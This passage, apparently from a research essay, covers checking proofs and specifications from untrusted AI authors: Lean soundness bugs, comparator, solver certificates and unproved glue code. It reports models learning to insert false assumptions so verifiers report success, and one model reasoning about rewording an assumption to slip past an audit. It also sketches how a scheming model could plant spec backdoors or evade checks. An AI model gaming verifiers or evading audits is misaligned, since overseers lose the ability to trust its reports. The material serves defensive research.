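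A specification without a reference is not necessarily empty. A program that doubles a number can carry the postcondition "the result equals 2x" in its own text, and that postcondition is complete even though it refers to nothing else. Having a reference doesn't prove much either, since the weak MaxCorrect passes the check. The check is still worth running against an untrusted author, because without it the proof may be about a formula that only the author has looked at.

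Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter pipeline that rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the separate specification. It produced fully verified Rust programs for two benchmarks, but 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on the other. Possible causes include a weak specification, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test harness and the tests themselves, and the figures don't separate these.

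Checking whether the specifications accept good outputs and reject bad ones gives a more direct measure. Of 1,316 programs from the same pipeline that had proofs and passed their tests, only 535 passed a set of checks that included this one and a comparison of preconditions. For the other 59%, the code seemed correct but the proof didn't show that it was.

When a specification fails its examples, the test harness needs checking before anyone concludes that the specification is wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) reports 469 cases in which model-written Lean specifications failed their examples, and 357 of them involved errors in the test harness.

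### Formulas that mislead their readers

Even a careful reader can misread a formal language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of problems in Lean. The problems are mathematical statements, not program specifications, but their writers also had to turn prose into formulas.

Arithmetic is a common trap. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and anything divided by 0 is 0. A bank's specification might permit a withdrawal only if balance − amount ≥ 0, with both as natural numbers. This condition is true for every withdrawal, however large, even though it looks like protection against overdrafts.

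Another mistake is to write a condition that nothing can meet. An early version of a problem about repeating sequences was meant to make N the smallest period, so it required that no number below N be a period. The writer forgot to exclude 0, which counts as a period of every sequence. No sequence could meet the condition, so the theorem about all such sequences was true only because there were none. Similarly, any program satisfies a specification with a contradictory precondition, because the specification applies only to inputs that meet the precondition, and none do.

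Software can find many of the contradictions in a specification. A reviewer can ask the verifier to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, from the precondition alone. If it succeeds, the precondition is contradictory and therefore worthless. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, accepts machine-checked objections to its own specifications, including proofs that no program can satisfy a particular specification and proofs that several specifications can't all be satisfied at once.

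Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checks raised 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. These counts are not error rates, because the audit covered 13 released versions of the five collections and counted the same problem again in each version, and because half of the certified findings were uses of an unproved axiom in a single collection. Many of the problems found made a statement harder to prove rather than easier. Two AI provers solved none of 20 statements with certified faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

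Errors can also make a statement too easy. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the specification. (A scheming author could hide this clue by making the proof long.)

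Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested AI models as reviewers on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was best at noticing missing requirements and wrong definitions, and much worse at judging whether a complicated formula kept the meaning of the prose. A trusted model of this sort is useful for deciding where people should look, if they can tolerate that many false alarms.

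### Five hundred real issues

Specifications are easier to write for single-function exercises than for real maintenance work. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue has a prose report, the maintainers' fix, and hidden tests used to check whether other fixes are correct.

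For each issue, an AI agent that can see the maintainers' fix translates the changed functions into a language a verifier can read. It then writes a specification for them and proves that the fixed version satisfies it. Verifying all the surrounding code would be infeasible, so the agent may write an *axiom*, an unproved statement of what a function does, for unchanged functions that the fix calls. Ma and colleagues did this separately with three verifiers. Since models wrote nearly everything, the quality depends on a series of checks, which the researchers call gates.

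| Gate | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Verification | The verifier accepts the translated fix |
| Discrimination | The verifier rejects the old, faulty code under the same specification |
| Mutation | The verifier rejects at least 80% of the copies of the fix with one small change |
| Hygiene | No language feature lets a step through without proof |
| Resolution | The maintainers' fix passes the hidden tests |
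| Axiom soundness | Every axiom holds when the real function runs on many inputs |
| Conformance | The translated fix and the real one agree on a large set of inputs |
| Soundness and completeness | Attackers find no correct code that the specification excludes and no wrong code that it allows |
| Property-based falsification | The verifier gives the right verdict on a stored set of correct and faulty programs |
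| Equivalence | An auditor can justify every step from the translated fix to the real one |
| Leakage | The specification does not give the fix away to models that will take the benchmark |

The attackers are AI agents that have not seen the maintainers' fix. They must submit programs or inputs, and the verifier or the real code decides whether an attack worked, so nobody has to trust the agents' opinion. One specification covered deleting a record in Django, a web framework. An early version allowed two wrong programs, both of which read counters that the real code could get only with an extra database query. The repair barred the code from reading any of the counters, rather than banning the two programs individually. Nineteen attack programs then reached the verifier, and none broke the specification. One did get a proof, but it was a correct fix with its steps in a different order, and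 it passed the project's tests.

Across this collection and a second one built the same way, the verifiers rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants and accepted 211. Passing the gate doesn't require a perfect score, because some mutants change nothing that matters. A uniqueness theorem, where available, is a stronger check because it covers every program, not just the mutants.

Ma and colleagues name three boundaries that no proof closes in their design:

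- Nothing can prove that a specification matches what people meant in prose.
- Nothing can prove that an axiom matches the unchanged function it describes.
- Nothing can prove that the translated fix matches the Python code that runs.

At all three boundaries they rely on tests and attacks instead. Only the boundary between prose and formula exists in every verification effort. The other two exist because the verifiers work on a translation of part of a large program, and a defender can shrink them by having new code written in a language the verifier reads directly.

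The collection shows that passing a test suite can be weak evidence that a patch is correct. Working without help, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the 500 issues. Attackers then looked for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the maintainers' fix, and only 58.2% of the issues still had a good patch. The drop of 26.8 points is about a quarter of all the issues and nearly a third of the patches that had passed, though the paper describes it as a quarter of the test-passing patches.

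When the model received a correct specification, it resolved 95.1% of issues on average, up from 85.0%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change. Told only that, it resolved 88.2%, or 92.3% on average in a set of repeated runs, so the specification itself added perhaps four to seven points. Having the model write its own specification first did not help, as it then resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of issues, depending on the verifier.

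When the model had to write only a specification, an average of 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The specifications rarely excluded legitimate inputs, made false claims about other functions or allowed the original bug. But 42.5% failed to cover everything the issue required, which Ma and colleagues call a lack of *faithfulness*. In four attempts at each issue with one of the verifiers, the model passed every time on 24% of the issues, never on 28%, and only sometimes on the rest.

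A second Django issue shows how a fix can have a valid proof and still be wrong. A form for entering dates crashed if somebody typed an enormous year. The maintainers made it return the text "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as invalid. The model made it return the enormous year as part of a date, which stopped the crash but let the bad input through. The model's specification distinguished only between dates that work and dates that don't, and didn't cover the returned text, so both fixes satisfied it. The verifier accepted the model's proof on the first attempt. In the same run, 69 of the 500 submissions had a valid proof but failed the tests.

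In a separate run where the model had to write only the specification, it misread this issue in the same way. Two drafts by one model are therefore less independent than they look, so a defender who compares drafts should get them from different models or people.

The written request can itself be wrong. One request to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, was to cap certain thresholds at 1, but the maintainers set the first one to infinity, and the tests require that value. A faithful translation of the request into a formula would have specified behaviour that the maintainers didn't want.

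These checks also had an advantage that a defender usually lacks, because the agents that wrote the specifications and the judges in the audit saw the maintainers' fix. In the date example, the judges rejected the specification because they knew about "0-0-0". Somebody who commissions new code has no correct version to compare with and has to get such details from the users during the first step.

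### Gaps that somebody put there

These error rates measure honest mistakes. Nobody told any of these models to sabotage a specification, and the formulas in the CLEVER and Lean collections were meant to be correct. The errors show that a faulty specification can get past a verifier and several readers, so a deliberately weakened one would not look unusual. The rates don't measure how often a scheming model would try this or how often a reviewer would catch it. Reviewers would probably miss more deliberate omissions than honest ones, because a saboteur could leave out a single case, while honest writers tend to forget a whole requirement.

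Suppose the specification for finding the largest number in a list has an extra clause that allows any answer when the list contains a certain secret number. Mutation tests miss this clause, because a program that returns the smallest element still violates the specification on ordinary lists. Checking the specification against known good and bad outputs also misses it, unless one of the test lists contains the secret number. A mutation test samples programs near a correct one, much as an ordinary test samples inputs, so both can miss a narrow exception.

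The uniqueness theorem does catch this clause, because the clause permits many answers for the same list. The saboteur could respond by requiring one wrong answer, the first element, whenever the secret number appears. The uniqueness theorem would then hold, but a program written by someone else who was honest would no longer satisfy the specification, and the attempt to prove it correct would fail at the planted exception.

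A defender can get a lot of protection from a uniqueness theorem together with a simple program from a trusted source that provably meets the specification. The simple program may be far too slow for real use, and the untrusted author then has to write a fast one that gives the same answers. But for many large systems, no simple trusted program exists, and writing one could take as much work as writing the system itself.

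This defence also assumes that the simple program does what people want, which can be false even when everybody has read the whole specification. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers for cryptography. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, turns a secret seed into a long series of numbers that nobody without the seed should be able to predict. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. On a large curve this is easy, but as far as anyone knows it is infeasible to work out the whole number from the starting point and the result.

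In a slightly simplified form, with s for the secret state and x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A, each round does the following:

- output: x(s·Q), with a few bits removed
- next state: x(s·P)

Now suppose that somebody knows a number e for which P = e·Q. They see an output, try the possible values of the few missing bits, and recover the point s·Q. Then they multiply it by e:

e·(s·Q) = s·(e·Q) = s·P

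The first coordinate of this point is the next secret state, and from there they can compute everything the generator will ever produce.

The standard listed P and Q without showing where Q came from. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points could know such a number. The method stayed in the standard until 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had led to reports that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness on purpose. Nobody has published the number e, so the backdoor is strongly suspected but not proven.

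Suppose an untrusted author implemented this method and gave a valid proof that the code follows the standard. The standard allows exactly one series of outputs for each seed, so the specification freedom is zero. An honest programmer's version that met the specification would contain the same backdoor. The verifier would reject a safer program that used a fresh random Q, because its outputs would differ from the standard's. Fixing a key as a function of random input bits therefore helps only if the function is sound.

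The missing requirement was that nobody should know e, which a formula about inputs and outputs doesn't cover. Cryptographers reduce the danger by taking constants from a source that leaves the designer little choice, such as the first digits of π. Reviewers can apply the same rule to any unexplained number, table or threshold in a specification and ask how its writer arrived at it. The rule can fail, because a designer can try many natural-looking ways of deriving a constant and keep the one that gives a convenient result.

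Dual_EC_DRBG shows that a public, exact and widely reviewed specification can carry a backdoor for years, and that experts may describe the flaw openly without getting it removed. It is only one case, and the people suspected of creating it had the influence to shape a national standard, so it is weak evidence of how likely a model is to attempt something similar.

### Freezing the reviewed version

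A *frozen specification* is one that has passed review and that the untrusted author can no longer change. The freeze has to cover the formula at the top of the file and every definition, axiom, constant and library it depends on. For example, if the author can edit the definition of MaxCorrect, it can change the requirement without editing the postcondition that uses MaxCorrect. The freeze should also fix the exact version of every library, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean's mathematical library changes quickly and that a statement's meaning can shift when a definition it uses changes.

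In one of their settings, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a specification and asked for a program with a proof. The model could have tried to make the proof easier by deleting clauses, but in each of four runs over the 500 issues, at least 99.9% of the 7,079 supplied clauses survived. Only one submission changed a clause and still passed. This is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but the model was not instructed to sabotage anything, and a scheming model would need to change only one clause that mattered. Tests with planted defects are needed to show how well a frozen specification holds up under attack.

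In the same runs, the model rewrapped comments, renamed variables and added helper functions, so at most one submission in each run of 500 returned the specification exactly as the model had received it. Enforcing a freeze by comparing the text character by character would have rejected nearly all of these harmless submissions. It is simpler to store the agreed version separately, ignore the copy the model returns, and check the proof against the stored version.

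Frozen specifications will sometimes be wrong. Trying to prove a formula is one of the best ways to find errors in it, and the agents in the CLEVER audit found many of the 80 faulty specifications that way. So the untrusted author needs a way to object to a specification. The safest objections are ones a machine can check, such as a proof that no program can satisfy the specification or a concrete input for which it requires something absurd.

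An objection can be correct and still come with a harmful suggestion. The author may have found a real contradiction and propose to fix it by dropping the clause that was in the author's way. Reviewers should accept the counterexample but write the repair themselves, then rerun the earlier checks. Rerunning them takes less work if the reviewers have kept the attacks. Ma and colleagues store every attack program with the verdict it should receive, so a later reviewer can replay the whole set against a new version and spend the time saved looking for new attacks.

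## Checking the proof without trusting its author

Once the specification is frozen, the untrusted author sends back a program and a proof, and the defender must check whether the proof is valid. The verifier does most of the checking, but even a verifier with no bugs can accept a worthless proof, because most verifiers let the author leave a step unproved.

### Steps the verifier takes on trust

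A *bypass* is a language feature that makes a verifier accept a step without proof. Honest authors need bypasses. Someone writing a long proof uses them as placeholders for the parts they haven't written yet, such as the word "sorry" in Lean. A program that reads a file calls code that the verifier can't check, so the programmer states what that code does and the verifier accepts that statement without proof.

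A dishonest author needs only one bypass to get sabotaged code past the verifier. The verifier rejected the list function with the planted line because the postcondition was false on the path through that line. If the author adds an assumption that the postcondition holds there, the verifier accepts the function. Assuming any contradiction there would also work, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

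Models find this shortcut by themselves when researchers reward them for passing the verifier. Philipp cites two research systems in which models write proofs for Verus. The model in AlphaVerus learned to assume something false, and AutoVerus's filter rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a training method around this problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, to teach models of up to 35 billion parameters to write verified programs. An automatic audit overrules the verifier if a submission changes the specification or adds a bypass. It looks for assumptions, for lemmas and functions stated without proof, and for instructions that exclude part of the program from checking. With Ω for the weighted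 share of the required proof steps that the verifier could establish, a number from 0 to 1, the scores are:

- Ω + 2 for a complete and honest proof
- Ω for an honest partial proof
- Ω − 1 for a proof of an altered specification
- Ω − 3 or less for a submission with a bypass
- −1.5 for submitting nothing

A false assumption can push Ω up to 1, but the score is then −2, which is worse than giving up.

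In one training episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model recognised this and filled the gap with an assumption, and the verifier reported complete success. The audit penalised the submission, and on its next turn the model reasoned openly about whether a reworded assumption would get past the audit. During training, the largest model's audit failures fell to 0.4% of submissions on the task of writing programs and proofs for the SWE-Proof issues, and to almost none on the Dafny tasks.

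These incidents show that models discover bypasses without being told about them, so a scheming model would presumably know about them too. They don't show that any model intended to cause harm. The models were learning to get an accepted verdict, and a bypass is the easiest way to get one. In the impossible task, the model wasn't hiding a bad program. Philipp, whose AI agents also produced convincing evidence for incorrect work, writes that the data do not distinguish honest error from gaming.

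The 0.4% figure also covers only what the audit can detect. If a model found a bypass missing from the audit's list, its submission would count as a success. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the audit is only as strong as the list. A scheming model could also avoid bypasses throughout training and use one later. A defender is safer listing what is permitted and refusing everything else, which Lean makes fairly easy.

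### Four levels of checking in Lean

Anything a Lean proof takes on trust appears as an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Three axioms are part of Lean's ordinary logic, and a defender can reject any proof that uses others. The Lean Language Reference describes four increasingly strong checks, one of which includes listing the axioms.

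| Check | What it adds | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest bugs in proof-writing tools | The authors of imported libraries are honest, and nobody has added a false axiom |
| Listing the axioms | Catches placeholders and added axioms in anything the theorem depends on | The authors of imported libraries are honest |
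| Replaying the stored proof with a tool called lean4checker | Catches theorems that somebody inserted without showing them to the kernel | Nobody has tampered with the stored files, the computer or the meaning of the theorem |
| Running a tool called comparator with an independent checker | Catches deliberately malicious proofs, and bugs that only some checkers have | The sandbox holds, comparator works, the checkers don't all fail at once, and Lean's logic is sound |

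At every level, somebody still has to make sure that the theorem means what the defender wants it to mean.

The editor's check marks can appear next to a false proof. In 2026 Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Soon afterwards, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed the same check marks next to a false proof of the theorem that fits in a screenshot. The security company had found the bug that made this possible while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

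The trick depended on *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code to settle a calculation instead of checking it in the kernel. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. The two answers contradicted each other, which made it possible to prove any statement, including Fermat's theorem. The error was not in the kernel. Listing the axioms immediately exposed the trick, because native evaluation had added a fourth. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report, and a fix for the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

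Native evaluation makes large calculations practical, so people use it in serious work. Philipp mentions a project in which agents write proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and part of the checking relies on Lean's compiler for this reason. When the author is untrusted, it is better to forbid native evaluation. Independent checkers can't check steps that use it anyway, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

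### A theorem the author never touched

Building a Lean file can run code that its author wrote. A Lean file can define its own notation and proof-search programs, and can even change how Lean reads the rest of the file. Mathematicians find this useful, but it means that the word "theorem" in a submission may not have its usual meaning. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two formal-methods practitioners, also warns that such code can write to disk and could alter the Lean installation itself, after which none of the installation's results could be trusted.

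The lean4checker tool doesn't solve this problem, because it runs after the build and trusts the format of the files that the build produced. Comparator separates the two sides from the start. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's developers made it for mathematics competitions between AI systems, where entrants have a reason to cheat. The process goes roughly as follows:

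1. The defender writes the required theorem in a *challenge* file, with a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. Comparator builds the submission in a *sandbox*, which stops the submission's code from writing to nearly all of the computer.
3. Still in the sandbox, a second program exports the result as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the submission proves the same theorem as the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is also the same.
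5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the proof in Lean's kernel and, if the defender has enabled this, in an independent checker called nanoda.

The sandbox protects the challenge file and the checking tools from the submission. The comparison in step 4 catches changes to the theorem's meaning. If the author has weakened the definition of a condition such as MaxCorrect, the comparison fails even though the theorem's statement looks the same. Comparator therefore enforces the freeze on the specification, including its definitions.

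The comparison proves nothing if the defender has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, perhaps just to see whether it works, because the submission may have altered the challenge file. The sandbox also has a known weakness. The recommended command includes a workaround, and according to the documentation, Linux 7.1 should fix the problem.

Checking a proof about a program is more complicated because the author also writes the program. Comparator allows for this with *definition holes*, where the challenge fixes a function's name and type but leaves its body open. Authors can exploit many such holes. In Lean's example, a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the author submits "the Riemann hypothesis", which is correct and easy to prove but useless. For a program, the room for such tricks is the specification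 freedom. If the theorem allows only one output for each input, the author can't use the hole to choose a different one, but with a looser theorem a person has to check what the author put in the hole.

### False theorems that the kernel accepted

All of this still depends on the kernel, and in 2026 AI models helped people find many kernel faults that experts had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify the compiler CompCert. Two faults in Lean followed in July.

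Patrick Hulin found one of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Programs running there already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator was not affected, because it keeps the submission's code away from the kernel that gives the final verdict.

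The other fault also got past comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted on a discussion site, traces the fault to a missing check on one part of certain data-type definitions. Lean does check that part when it reads ordinary source code, but a program can send a definition directly to the kernel.

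The false disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda. That version had a separate bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed the week before, and Kumar's proof exploited both that bug and the missing check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both checkers.

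More fixes followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false theorem pass comparator if the defender ran only Lean's own kernel. Later that month, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026) described another gap in the checks on data-type definitions. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair.

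These counts are hard to turn into a probability. They depend partly on how hard people looked, and an untrusted author can no longer use the faults that have been fixed. The people who reported the faults also did not want to exploit them secretly. But an untrusted author could use any unfixed fault it finds first, and AI models found the bugs counted here.

### What a second checker adds

A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will usually fail in another that was written independently. Slides from Lean (2026) list four kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean, and note that disagreement between them can reveal bugs that one kernel alone would miss. Checking a proof with several kernels works very well against honest mistakes, since unrelated bugs would have to let the same false proof through by chance.

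It works less well against an attacker, who can combine the bugs deliberately, as the Collatz proof did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an untrusted author has a 10% chance of knowing a usable fault in any one checker, that these chances are independent, and that it can always combine the faults in one proof. Then the chance of getting past all of them is:

- one checker: 0.1, or 10%
- two checkers: 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%
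- three checkers: 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the three checkers share the faulty code, the chance stays at 10%. *Lean4Lean*, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official kernel in July because its developers had carried over the official treatment of data types. Checkers written by different people from the same description could also repeat any mistake in it.

There are now many independent checkers. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, listed 36 entries in late November 2026, though some are variants of others. Its test suite includes 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject. Lean's official kernel and the current version of nanoda rejected all of them, while several other entries accepted at least one. Passing the tests shows only that a checker handles these particular proofs correctly, and many of them are in the suite only because someone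 thought of the trick they use.

Running a second checker takes little computation. On the Arena's standard measure of processor time, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check the whole of Lean's main mathematical library, and nanoda takes 16. A defender can therefore run several checkers on every submission, choosing ones with little code in common and keeping them all up to date. The untrusted author should have no influence over which versions the defender uses.

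### Solver answers that nobody can inspect

Dafny and Verus rely on an automatic solver instead of a small kernel. To verify the list function, they in effect have the solver search for a list that makes the postcondition false. If the solver finds one, it returns "satisfiable" and an example that anybody can check. If there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable" with nothing to check. Verus accepts a function when its solver, Z3, returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Philipp notes that Z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs.

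The solver can make its answer checkable by writing down its reasoning in a *certificate*. Philipp gives a tiny example with two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of x and y meets all four conditions, because each one rules out exactly one of the four combinations. Here a person can simply try them all. With 300 statements there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the certificate gives reasons instead:

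5. x must be true, by conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail.
6. The conditions contradict each other, by 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 then fails.

Each step in the certificate lists the earlier conditions it needs, in the order the checker should use them. The checker follows these references and never has to search, which keeps it small enough for people to prove it correct. The solver can then be as complicated as its developers like, because a wrong answer won't come with a certificate that passes.

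Real queries from a verifier also involve arithmetic and other theories, so their certificates have to justify every simplification the solver made, as well as facts such as that no number is both above and below zero. Philipp extended Z3 to produce such certificates. When Z3 cannot justify a step, it marks an explicit gap in the certificate, and any proof that relies on the gap fails. All 3,726 solver queries from verifying 20 Rust packages passed, and checking them took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages. The packages came from Philipp's own project, so this result doesn't show how often the method would work on other people's code. The method also doesn't yet cover some kinds of queries, such as those about text strings.

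Philipp's tests also revealed errors in existing tools. Three proof checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable problems had no solution. One of them allowed the final step even when the named conditions led to no contradiction, so it would have accepted step 6 above whatever that step cited, even nothing. Another misread numbers written in an unusual way and mistook one variable for another. Five solvers, including Z3, wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" to some problems, though none of these solver errors could occur in the queries that Philipp certified. The developers of several tools fixed the errors in them within days.

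A solver called Sundance failed in a different way. A query file can state a condition temporarily, withdraw it, and go on to another question. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it could derive a contradiction using a condition that no longer applied and produce a valid proof of the wrong problem. As in comparator, the remedy is for the checker to read the original problem itself and make sure that the proof is about that problem.

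Even this doesn't check how Verus translates the Rust program into queries, and Philipp knows of three bugs in this translation in the version he tested. Each one lets an ordinary-looking program prove something false without any bypass. The mistake is already in the query, so the solver is correct to answer "unsatisfiable" and the certificate is valid. Philipp's own certificate checkers have some protection, since every certificate they accept also has to satisfy a checker built without Verus. A typical program that an untrusted author writes in Verus has no such second check. This is a reason to prefer a proof assistant with a small kernel for the most critical components, or at least to bar the author from using the rarer features of Rust.

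### The dispute over adversarial robustness

Some formal-methods researchers conclude from problems like these that interactive theorem proving is not *adversarially robust*, meaning that it can't be relied on when somebody is trying to deceive it. Authors can add axioms, and some proof assistants have a mode that lets the user simply vouch for a piece of code. Lean lets a file reprogram much of the system that reads it. People also keep finding proofs of contradictions. In January 2026, the public bug tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 of them, nine of which were still open.

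One reply is that these weaknesses come from a lack of effort. Proof assistants were developed for mathematicians who wanted true theorems, so their developers had little reason to defend against malicious files, though nothing in the logic prevents it. Comparator supports this reply because it removes a whole class of attacks with fairly ordinary engineering. The July faults also support it because, according to the postmortem, the Collatz bug was in the implementation and not in Lean's underlying theory. But when people first made this argument, they could add that Lean's kernel had no known holes, which stopped being true within a few months.

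The most ambitious way to fix the kernel is to prove it correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs for parts of a Lean checker, and the work exposed a soundness bug. The checks on data-type definitions, where the Collatz bug was, are among the last parts without such a proof. This work addresses the right problem, but a fully proved Lean kernel doesn't exist yet, so a defender who has to accept code today can't rely on one.

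*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet by two practitioners on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator, get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take 48 hours or more to expose as flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem.

Max, who is betting that this will happen, has worked with formal methods for about eight years and has a background in security. Max's main argument is that AI companies have strong reasons to use proof checkers as a source of rewards in training, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max considers it unclear whether people went looking for all of them or models found some while trying to get a reward.

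Thomas, who writes and reviews the programs that extend Lean, expects more kernel bugs and more cheating models but doubts that a deception would last long. He argues that such tricks tend to be fragile and that Lean gives experts many ways to examine a suspicious proof. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The exported proof is also plain data, so experts can study it without running any of the attacker's code. Thomas worries more about volume, since a model could hide a small trick in 100 million lines.

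Thomas's argument is convincing for famous conjectures but less reassuring for someone accepting routine code. Experts would examine a disproof of the Collatz conjecture because it would be sensational, but nobody gathers to examine a proof that a file parser is correct, because everybody expects that result. A saboteur would therefore choose a dull theorem, and the 48 hours of expert scrutiny would never start.

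A defender can partly make up for this by keeping the exported proof of every component and rechecking them all whenever a checker gets a soundness fix. A proof that exploited the old bug would then fail, even if no person had ever looked at it. The component may have been running for months by then, so rechecking is no substitute for catching the false proof before deployment. But a scheming model would have to consider that its false proof will stay on file and that any later version of the checker might expose it.

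## Dealing with code that has no proof

Nearly every useful program contains some code without a checked proof. The *verification boundary* separates this code from the proved code. Much of the unproved code is *glue code*, which connects the proved parts to each other, to files, to networks and to users. An untrusted author who can't get sabotage past the verifier can put it in the unproved code instead.

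### Why some code stays outside

A verifier works from a mathematical description of a programming language that doesn't include disks, network cards or users. Suppose a program requests a random number from the operating system. Whether the number is unpredictable depends on the machine, so no theorem about the program's text can establish it. The engineer instead puts the request in a *wrapper*, a small function with a stated contract, and the verifier assumes without proof that the function meets the contract.

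*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language made for verification. The code that handles random numbers and network connections is in wrappers that are exempt from proof. SPARK's verifier checks that the rest of the program uses each wrapper according to its contract, but it doesn't check the code inside the wrapper. A dishonest author could therefore write a wrapper that returns predictable "random" numbers without causing any proof to fail.

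Calls to code in another language have the same problem, because the verifier can't read that code. Nearly every program also depends on a *runtime*, the software that manages memory and other resources while the program runs. Engineers usually write runtimes in a language like C++, without proofs.

Parsers, which turn raw bytes into structured data, can have proofs, and some in the SPARK collection do. Many others lack them only because nobody has done the work. A defender should distinguish code that could have a proof from code that can't, since more proof effort helps with an unproved parser but not with a network card.

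Honest programmers' bugs have long been concentrated in code that has no proof. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The verified compiler CompCert did far better. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), about six years of processor time turned up no wrong translation in the version then under development. The bugs that Yang, Chen and colleagues did find in CompCert were in its front end, which had no proof.

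Fonseca and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 from three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines at once. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results, according to the abstract Jones (2017) quoted in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the thin layers that connect the proved code to the outside, according to a further passage Faria (2017) quoted in reply. The researchers found none in the proved protocols in more than eight months of searching.

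### A hundred million runs of lean-zip

A more recent test used lean-zip, the compression program with a proved round trip, which ten AI agents had written. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing all theorems and documentation from the code so that a Claude agent wouldn't know it was verified and give up early. Over a weekend, the agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, wrote 48 hostile files by hand, and used several tools that detect memory errors.

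In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two other faults.

One was in Lean's runtime, which is separate from the kernel that checks proofs. When a program asks for space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own bookkeeping. Processor arithmetic on 64-bit numbers starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for the largest possible request the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23

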